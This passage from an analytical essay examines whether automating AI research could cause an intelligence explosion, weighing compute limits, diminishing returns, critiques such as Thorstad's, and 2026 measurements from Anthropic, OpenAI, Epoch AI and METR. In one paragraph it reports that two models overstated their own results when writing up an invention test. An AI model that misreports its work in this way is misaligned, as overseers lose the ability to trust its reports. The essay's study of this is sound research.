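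The other model counts experiments instead of raw compute, because a test on a tiny model may reveal little about the largest ones. It estimates how many near-full-size experiments a company can run by dividing its research compute by the compute it spends on training. If both grow a hundredfold, the number of experiments stays the same. Better algorithms don't change it either, since they improve the experiments and the main models equally. This model estimates σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

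The data don't show which model is right, because both fit the same history. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as it got cheaper relative to wages, which suggests that compute was replacing labour. But full-size experiments got more expensive relative to wages, because AI models were growing so fast. If those experiments are what matters, companies were paying more and more for something they couldn't do without. The baseline model has somewhat better data behind it. But if it were correct, adjusting for training compute shouldn't change its estimate, and the adjustment changes the estimate completely.

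The figures for research compute are also very rough. Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio that a news outlet reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. The contrast holds in most of their robustness checks, but a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the baseline σ to 0.89. A σ below 1 implies a limit, but with equal weights that limit is more than 300 times the original research effort, so in practice 0.89 differs far less from 1 than from 0.

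The best reply to the compute objection is that AI could learn more from small experiments. Researchers already predict how large models will perform from a series of much smaller ones. If a test a thousandth of the size is good enough, the same compute can run a thousand of them. But a one-off improvement would speed up progress without removing the compute limit, so AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from even smaller tests, and nobody knows how small useful tests can get.

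### Ideas that get harder to find

Research in many fields yields less and less for the same effort. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) cites drug research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He expects the same in AI, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

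Research productivity is probably falling, but that doesn't have to slow progress. Chips kept improving at a steady rate because companies paid for a huge increase in research. Better AI itself adds to research effort, which is enough to speed up progress if λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort, is above 1.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects published estimates of this ratio. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated it for computer chess, Ho and Whitfill (2025) for language models and computer vision, and Davidson and Houlden for computer vision.

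| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models, the most relevant field, is entirely above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that, using central values like Ho and Whitfill's, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. This assumes that the ratio stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

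The true uncertainty is probably wider than these ranges, because both halves of the ratio are hard to measure. Three common estimates of the yearly gain in AI software efficiency are between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold. Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and found a total gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. But all except 2.6-fold of that gain came from changes that help large models more than small ones, so without growing compute, software might have improved by only about 9% a year.

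A company whose compute stops growing could still progress faster than 9% a year, because its compute would still be enormous. If it discovered a design that helps only large models, it would benefit immediately. But finding such a design may take large experiments, which the shortage of compute could limit.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, but total research inputs have grown about 3.2-fold a year if they include compute for experiments. With efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, the ratio is 1.07 (above the threshold) if effort means staff alone, and 0.80 (below it) if effort includes compute.

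AIs doing research might also duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do. In an online exchange prompted by *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a critic objected that copies of one AI all have the same blind spots, while each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine copying Ava, a talented researcher. A company that hires more people has to accept weaker candidates, but every copy is as good as Ava and can learn new things.

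The critic conceded that a few Avas would be nearly as good as hoped, but thought that a company staffed entirely by them would be a "groupthink factory". Such groupthink could well be enough to matter. If β is 0.4 and extra duplication lowers λ from 0.6 to 0.3, the growth exponent falls from 1.2 to 0.9.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how much AI progress now speeds up further AI progress. They calculate that each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities must make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. Since coding agents appeared, the gain per point has been about 9%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure and add that it has been rising, so it is better evidence about September 2026 than about 2027.

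### Work that AI can't do yet

Thorstad points out that if AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. For example, a research project might involve 90 days of work that AI can do and 10 days that only people can do. If AI works ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 days instead of 100. If AI works a hundred times as fast, the project takes just under 11 days. It can never take less than 10 days, however fast AI becomes, because the human work still takes that long.

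This calculation assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives a more general limit. If AI labour is unlimited and people concentrate on the share u of tasks that AI can't do, research effort can rise to at most (1/u)^(1/(1 − σ)) times its original level, where σ measures how well work on some tasks can replace work on others.

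| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times | 366 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 134,000 times |

Thorstad's example corresponds to σ = 0. Even in that case, the limit rises tenfold when AI goes from doing 90% of the tasks to doing 99%, so an explosion doesn't require AI to do everything, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough. A single task that AI never learned would impose a permanent limit, and some researchers think deciding which ideas are worth pursuing might be such a task. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard for AI or how much they will slow the rest.

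### Training runs, factories and laboratories

Training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose developers need nine months to design a new model and three to train it. If AI makes the design work 30 times as fast, the cycle falls from twelve months to 3.3, but speeding up the design further cannot bring it below three.

Developers can partly avoid the delay of training a new model by repeatedly improving one they have already trained. They can also train more efficiently. A fourfold gain in efficiency would cut a three-month training run to about three weeks for the same ability, but a company in a race may prefer to spend the full three months on a better model. Ord's analysis of generation times shows that a minimum cycle length rules out infinite growth but still allows very fast growth.

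Better chips take much longer. They require mining materials, building factories and generating power, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He also notes that chip makers are running up against limits set by heat, cost and the size of atoms. This is a strong objection to an explosion that depends on new hardware, but it does much less to rule out a software intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate in which hardware lowers the price of a given level of AI performance by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while better algorithms lower it by a factor of about three, at least in open-weight models.

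Data may be a more immediate constraint. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can instead learn from their own attempts where a computer can check the results. This is partly true of AI research, since an AI system can change a training method and measure whether the model improves. Checking results takes longer in biology, where someone has to grow the cells or treat the patients and wait.

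AI might become very good at AI research without improving nearly as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that help to improve AI from the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs. The feedback loop could accelerate even if only narrow capabilities improved. A company's benchmark scores might then rise sharply without its drug trials getting any faster.

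### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticises the singularity hypothesis, which is a much stronger claim than that AI will speed up AI research. Under this hypothesis, the general intelligence of self-improving AI grows at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level, and humanity's future then depends on such machines. Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and argues that its leading philosophical defenders haven't provided any.

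David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers would produce at least proportionately more intelligent machines. His evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person, with only fairly small differences in ability, would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still designed no computers.

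Nick Bostrom modelled the speed of AI improvement as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. The model requires recalcitrance to fall as AI becomes more capable, but Thorstad argues that past evidence suggests it rises. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

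These are good objections to Chalmers and Bostrom, but the evidence from performance is weaker than it looks, because whether progress in chess counts as linear depends on the scale used to measure it. One reader of an online *Summary* of the paper suggested doing without a measure of intelligence. If the cost of AI work equivalent to a year of a researcher's time falls fast enough, the amount of research can explode however one defines intelligence. The reader admitted that this doesn't prove AI would become orders of magnitude smarter than people.

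The same reader doubted that accelerating growth is so extraordinary, since the world economy's growth has accelerated over the very long run. This reply is weak because growth can accelerate for a long time and then level off, and Thorstad gives world population as an example. A period of acceleration is therefore little evidence that AI will become vastly more intelligent than people.

Other defenders concede part of his argument. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

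Thorstad says it "should be uncontroversial" that the singularity hypothesis is false. He seems to have a strong case against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude of intelligence, but a much weaker one against a thousandfold increase in AI research labour. The economic models of that increase already assume that ideas get harder to find, as he acknowledges, and most of the estimates of λ/β came out after his paper.

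### Cheaper work and harder work

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI shares the objection that standard growth models let enough weak researchers replace any brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), he therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on research tasks it can already perform, and it includes doing those tasks better. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform at all. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks, leaving less for each.

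In the model, each kind of progress has a return that must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, which gives the 1.07 already mentioned. Capability is harder to measure, because no public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days after 2023. About 46% of that growth came from better software and the rest from more training compute.

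Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people, based on how long skilled people took to do 96 of METR's tasks. With σ between tasks at 0.61, the capability return is 3.45. This means that each doubling of total research effort raises the limit set by human work about elevenfold, when a twofold rise would be enough.

Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges:

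| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both returns | – | – | 49% |

The 49% depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Its growth rate is by far the largest source of uncertainty. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli concludes that an explosion is plausible but uncertain, and that better data on efficiency would do most to settle the question.

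The evidence for the capability estimate is thin, even though the estimate appears to leave a comfortable margin. The 60% figure depends on just 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours, and the value of σ comes from a model of the whole economy because nobody has measured it for AI research. The efficiency estimate is also sensitive to the finding that software would improve by only 9% a year without more compute. That finding has a one-sixth weight, and leaving it out raises the return from 1.07 to about 1.26.

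The model leaves out compute for experiments, so a shortage of it could stop an explosion even when both returns are above 1. But the model also understates the chance of an explosion in one way, by treating superhuman judgement about what to research as only a gain in efficiency.

Tadepalli suggests that governments that want to prevent an intelligence explosion limit efficiency. At the central estimate, cutting the efficiency return by about 6% would be enough. If the true return is at the top of its range, the cut would have to be 60%, and if it is below 1, no limit is needed.

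### Which objections rule out an acceleration

Diminishing returns alone could rule out a self-sustaining acceleration. If λ/β is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, even when AI does all the research and has plenty of compute. Progress could still jump when millions of AI researchers first arrived, but it would then slow. If σ were close to zero, a shortage of compute would prevent even that jump. Current evidence neither establishes nor excludes either condition.

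The other objections mostly imply limits on how far or how fast AI could accelerate its own progress. Tasks that AI can't do would hold research to a fixed multiple of its original level only if their share stopped shrinking, but a share that shrank too slowly would also prevent a lasting acceleration. Long training runs would limit the speed of progress, and slow chip factories would matter once software had little room left to improve. Thorstad's arguments are good reasons to doubt that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude, but not to doubt that it would begin.

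A limited acceleration could still be very large. Suppose AI efficiency is doubling every year when AI labour suddenly becomes practically unlimited. With σ at 0.8, equal weights and λ at 0.6, progress becomes 5.3 times as fast, but it can't accelerate further without more compute. If β is 0.4, the pace then falls as ideas get harder to find, and it returns to its original level after six more doublings. By then AI is 64 times as efficient, after just under three years instead of the six it would have taken at the original pace.

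## How much AI research AI does now

In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the new code at Anthropic. In October, OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of the shorter research tasks that staff gave them. Neither figure measures how much faster AI is improving. Companies track code, tasks and spending because they are easy to count, but all three can grow enormously while progress speeds up only a little.

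### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it was automated. The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work,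 but did none of it entirely alone.

Claude may well overrate its own contribution, but a constant bias wouldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The cut-off between levels might explain part of the rise. If AI's part in a large group of tasks grew from 45% to 55% of the work, all of those tasks could move from "collaborates" to "leads" at once, and the headline figure would jump even though the work had changed only modestly.

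According to Anthropic's October securities filing, reported by the news site Infobae, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In June, Anthropic had put the increase at eightfold but, according to the news site Tokenfeed, said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. In a survey, 130 employees estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

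OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in September, reports that the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and that its median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October the median was $2,400, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at about $23,000 a day. But these figures count failed runs as well as successful ones.

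Success rates are more informative. A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimated how often agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
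| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give agents. It understates improvement if researchers assign harder tasks as agents get better, and overstates it if they learn what agents do well and stop assigning other tasks. An AI classifier judged the outcomes in the September report, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear.

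People still provide most of the direction. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote. Anthropic's June essay describes large gaps in Claude's judgement in choosing goals.

### Longer tasks

METR tests models on the same tasks over time, so changes in what researchers ask for don't affect its results. In a November 2026 report on models' ability to do AI research, METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working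 days, on a new and harder set of tasks.

That pace is about a fifth faster than the doubling every 131 days in Tadepalli's model. The tasks are mostly software because software has clear criteria for success and agents can check their own work, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains. METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested at coding and optimisation, and that models are improving at work that is hard to score.

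A 27-hour horizon means that AI has a 50% chance of success on a 27-hour task, not that it can be left alone for 27 hours. If a project consists of four such tasks with independent outcomes, an agent completes all four about 6% of the time. METR also publishes the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is always much shorter. That figure is more useful to a research manager who has no time to check every result.

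### Can AI invent a better method?

Most of these measurements use tasks that someone has already specified. An intelligence explosion would also require AI to find improvements that nobody has described to it. Two experiments in 2026 tested this ability more directly.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI chose a training method that people had recently invented and asked two models that had never seen it to come up with something as good. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

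Epoch AI then tested two newer models. They did better but still did not fully solve the task. They also had prior knowledge of the human method, so the test partly measured their memory.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions that human researchers had already worked on, so the agents could not draw on published answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both results.

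One training method and two research questions are a very small sample, and the models in the July study are already old. But in both experiments, as in the companies' own data, AI was much better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth doing or whether it has worked. The inflated write-ups are also a practical problem, because a company that let agents judge their own inventions would have overestimated how successful both of Epoch AI's models were.

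Despite these failures, AI can still help make AI better. Much of the progress in AI comes from modest improvements, bug fixes and well-run experiments, and a company can do this work faster with agents, even if the agents never produce an original idea.

### From more code to faster progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 20 spent writing code and 80 spent choosing ideas, designing experiments, checking code and interpreting results. If AI makes writing code eight times as fast, those 20 days shrink to 2.5 and the whole project takes 82.5 days, which makes the researchers about 21% faster.

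The effect on AI progress is smaller still. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally and compute stays the same, a 21% rise in research labour makes algorithms improve about 10% faster, because the square root of 1.21 is 1.10. Companies also improve their models by training them with more compute. If that accounts for half of all progress and its pace doesn't change, the eightfold rise in coding speed makes overall progress 5% faster.

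Additional code can even slow research down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. If reviewing the additional code takes five more days in the example, the researchers' gain drops from 21% to 14%. People also write different code when writing it takes almost no effort, such as a dashboard for an experiment they will run once. That probably explains much of Anthropic's increase from eight times the code in June to more than 45 times in the third quarter, since nobody there thinks research sped up more than fivefold over the summer.

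Completed tasks are a better measure than lines of code, but they too can increase without advancing the research. An agent might monitor a training run overnight in a researcher's place, but if she spends the next day waiting for compute, the research is no further along.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best estimate of the speed of AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

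Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an estimate that progress on well-specified tasks has been roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as in the eighteen months or so before. Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

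METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than the overall doubling.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's conclusion that no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns it saw would stop progress from accelerating further. This bears directly on the objections that limited compute and harder-to-find ideas will slow progress, but it would be much more convincing if the public could see the reasons for it.

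The redactions matter for a disputed number, how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at roughly a doubling, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly crossed it, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

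*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reverses the calculation in the coding example to estimate what a doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If better algorithms account for about half of progress, they have to arrive around three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If labour and compute matter equally, that takes about nine times the research labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. She then raises the figure to perhaps ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

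Anthropic's staff informally say that AI multiplies their work by about twelve, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. Their estimate isn't strong support, because METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff in May and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools were far weaker than today's, but there is no reason to think people have become better judges of their own speed.

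A tenfold gain in research labour is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. If people still did even a fifth of the work at their old speed, researchers could be at most five times as fast. So either AI has sped up almost everything that Anthropic's researchers do, including choosing ideas, or Cotra's model overestimates the labour needed to speed up progress, or the index overstates how much progress has sped up. The third explanation is at least partly right if the 1.4 for all developers is a better guide than the 1.9. Some acceleration is very likely, given that METR's plausible range starts at 1.3, but its size is much less certain than "twice as fast" suggests.

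### What researchers expected in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (March 2026). The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before METR's period of faster progress began. Seven of the participants worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

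This doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers agree. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found many of them by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" or by asking participants to suggest others. Someone who dismisses the idea is less likely to have written about it or to spend an hour discussing it. Sixteen of the interviews also included technical doubts about explosive growth, so accepting the premise didn't always mean expecting an explosion. Company researchers, who had seen more of the technology but also had more reason to believe in it, mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

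The interviews are most useful for what people said would change their minds, because some of those things have since nearly happened. One company researcher proposed watching for a 40-hour time horizon, which he thought might be five doublings away. The time horizon is now 27 hours, less than one doubling away. A nonprofit researcher suggested a tenfold boost to AI researchers' work. Cotra infers a boost of that size and Anthropic's staff report one, although nobody has measured it properly. A doctoral student wanted to see AI propose a new approach to the later stages of training and show that it worked on a large model. Experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the models they tested could not yet do this. Fifteen participants had drawn the same distinction between having research ideas and carrying them out, and usually expected having the ideas to be harder.

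### Has any AI system improved itself?

At the end of 2025, El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no evidence supported the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that no system had ever shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". In experiments that attempted it, modest gains had levelled off after a cycle or two, and people had made every major advance in AI model design.

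A year later, his claim is still true because it specifies "autonomous". Claude did none of the measured work at Anthropic entirely alone, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. His point about who makes the major advances also fits Epoch AI's experiment.

But a feedback loop can include people. If AI makes human researchers faster, and they use the time saved to build better AI, each generation helps produce the next long before any system works alone. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. El Louadi treats the lack of an autonomous system as evidence that no acceleration is under way, but METR's estimate is strong evidence that acceleration began around the time he was writing.

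His statistics were weak even then. One graph shows AI improving smoothly from 2012 to 2025, with no sign of self-improvement. But he calculated the line from the growth in training compute, using a standard formula for how much models improve with compute, so it couldn't show any acceleration caused by better algorithms. Another graph compares rising research spending with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but they had to shrink as scores approached the maximum of 100%.

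### What would show a self-sustaining acceleration

A doubling in the pace of progress could be a one-off gain or the start of an acceleration that sustains itself.

Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubled every 12 months before AI began to help, and the first doubling with AI's help takes six months. At one company, the speedup happens only once, so every later doubling also takes six months. At another, each later doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, as in the earlier example with β at 0.4.

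| Time since AI began to help | One-off speed-up | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times as efficient | 4.5 times |
| 2 years | 16 times | 38 times |

The two are almost impossible to tell apart after one year, which is all METR's estimate covers. The most useful data would therefore be measurements, taken every few months, of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, along with the company's research compute and staff numbers. If the compute needed halved in less and less time while research compute and staff grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic and OpenAI have the data for this. A raw index score isn't enough, because it also rises when a company trains a bigger model.

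A company could also directly measure how much its AI helps by randomly assigning similar research projects to teams with the newest model and teams with the model from six months earlier. The teams would get equal compute, and people who didn't know which model each team had used would judge the results. This would replace the staff surveys, and repeating it with each new model would show whether the gain per generation was growing. The only estimate so far is a rough one by Cunningham and colleagues.

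Epoch AI's invention test would also be worth repeating, each time with a human method too recent for the models to have seen. A rise from 15% of the human gain to well over 100%, on many methods and with human graders, would mean AI had taken over the part of research where people are still clearly ahead. The remaining measurement, which Ord wants governments to require, is the time from one generation of AI to the next. If agents finish more and more of the tasks but new models still take just as long to arrive, something between those tasks and a finished model is limiting the pace.

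## How the three outcomes can cause, delay or rule out one another

Few combinations of the three outcomes are impossible. A permanent stall in AI technology would rule out an intelligence explosion, and a company with lasting power to set its own prices could not lose its profits in a price war. Otherwise, one outcome mostly makes another more or less likely, and which of these it does can depend on timing or on who has cash.

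### What a bust would do to AI research

An investment bust would slow AI progress mainly by slowing the growth of compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from Forethought, estimates that the compute used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms have tripled training efficiency each year, and improvements to models after their initial training have added roughly another factor of three. Together these give a gain of about 40-fold a year. If a bust froze compute and changed nothing else, the gain would drop to 9-fold, and a year's progress at the earlier rate would take about 20 months. The real delay would probably be longer, since researchers also need compute to find better algorithms.

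In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that the damage would last because investment would be hard to restart once it stopped. Better chips drive AI progress in the long run, but short-run progress depends on investment, which depends on market sentiment.

A bust could also speed up research for a while, because the data centres would still be there. Suppose a company uses 60% of its compute to serve customers and 20% for experiments. If customer usage falls by a third, the company can move the idle machines to research and double its experiments. But it would still have to pay for electricity and staff with less revenue, so only an owner with other profits, such as Google, could do this. If better software alone could already sustain an acceleration, a bust would come too late to prevent it.

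### Who would own what was left

OpenAI still loses more than a dollar for every dollar it earns and relies on investors to cover the difference. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have older businesses that pay their bills. A bust that cut off outside money would therefore hurt the independent AI companies first.

The survivors could also buy equipment cheaply. If a bankrupt developer's $10 billion data centre sells for $3 billion, the buyer needs only 30% as much income from it to earn the same return, and can undercut anyone who paid full price. Credit is scarce in a crisis, so the buyers would probably be the few companies that can pay without borrowing.

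An AI bust would spread ownership if the largest AI companies were the ones selling assets, or if universities, start-ups and public bodies could afford to buy them at the reduced prices. Cheap rented chips and open-weight models would let many small companies offer AI at prices the old leaders could not match. The case that a bust would concentrate ownership seems stronger, but it rests on reasoning about who has cash, not on data from past AI busts.

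### How a lead of months could become a large gap

Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap in ability between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. For two companies following the same path three months apart, the table compares steady doubling every 12 months with the earlier accelerating example, in which β is 0.4 and efficiency would become infinite after 7.7 years if nothing intervened.

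| Time since the acceleration began | Leader's advantage, steady growth | Leader's advantage, accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 years | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 7 years | 1.2 times | 4.4 times |
| 7.5 years | 1.2 times | 42 times |

The rival is never more than three months behind, and the gap is small for most of the period. A government that waited for a clear winner before acting would therefore have very little time left.

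The gap widens only if the leader keeps its discoveries to itself. Rivals can hire its staff, steal its models or train their own models on its answers, a method known as distillation. The gap would also close if the leader reached a limit, because the follower would reach the same limit three months later. But if the leader had already used its advantage to gain control of armies or chip factories, it might not need to stay ahead.

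### Whether fewer companies would make a slowdown easier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research.

Agreement is easier among a few companies. If each independently has a 90% chance of keeping to a deal, the chance that all of them keep it is 73% with three companies and 35% with ten. Some evidence suggests that a small group can act together. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for slower progress. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells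 them chips, had dissented two days earlier. Public agreement is easy, though, and a promise to slow down is harder to keep if one company thinks it is about to win.

A single dominant company would face no pressure from rivals and little outside pressure. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, but it would struggle to do that to a company that ran its tax offices and air defences. The pace of AI development would then depend on what the company's owners wanted. If one company dominated in the United States and another in China, the pressure from rivals would remain, because the two companies would still be racing each other.

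### When AI's success harms the economy

AI could also damage the economy by working too well. CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment is 10.2% and shares are 38% below their peak. CitriniResearch calls it a scenario, not a prediction. In it, companies replace office workers with AI, and the workers spend less. Businesses that sell to them lose revenue, so they buy more AI to cut costs, and more workers lose their jobs.

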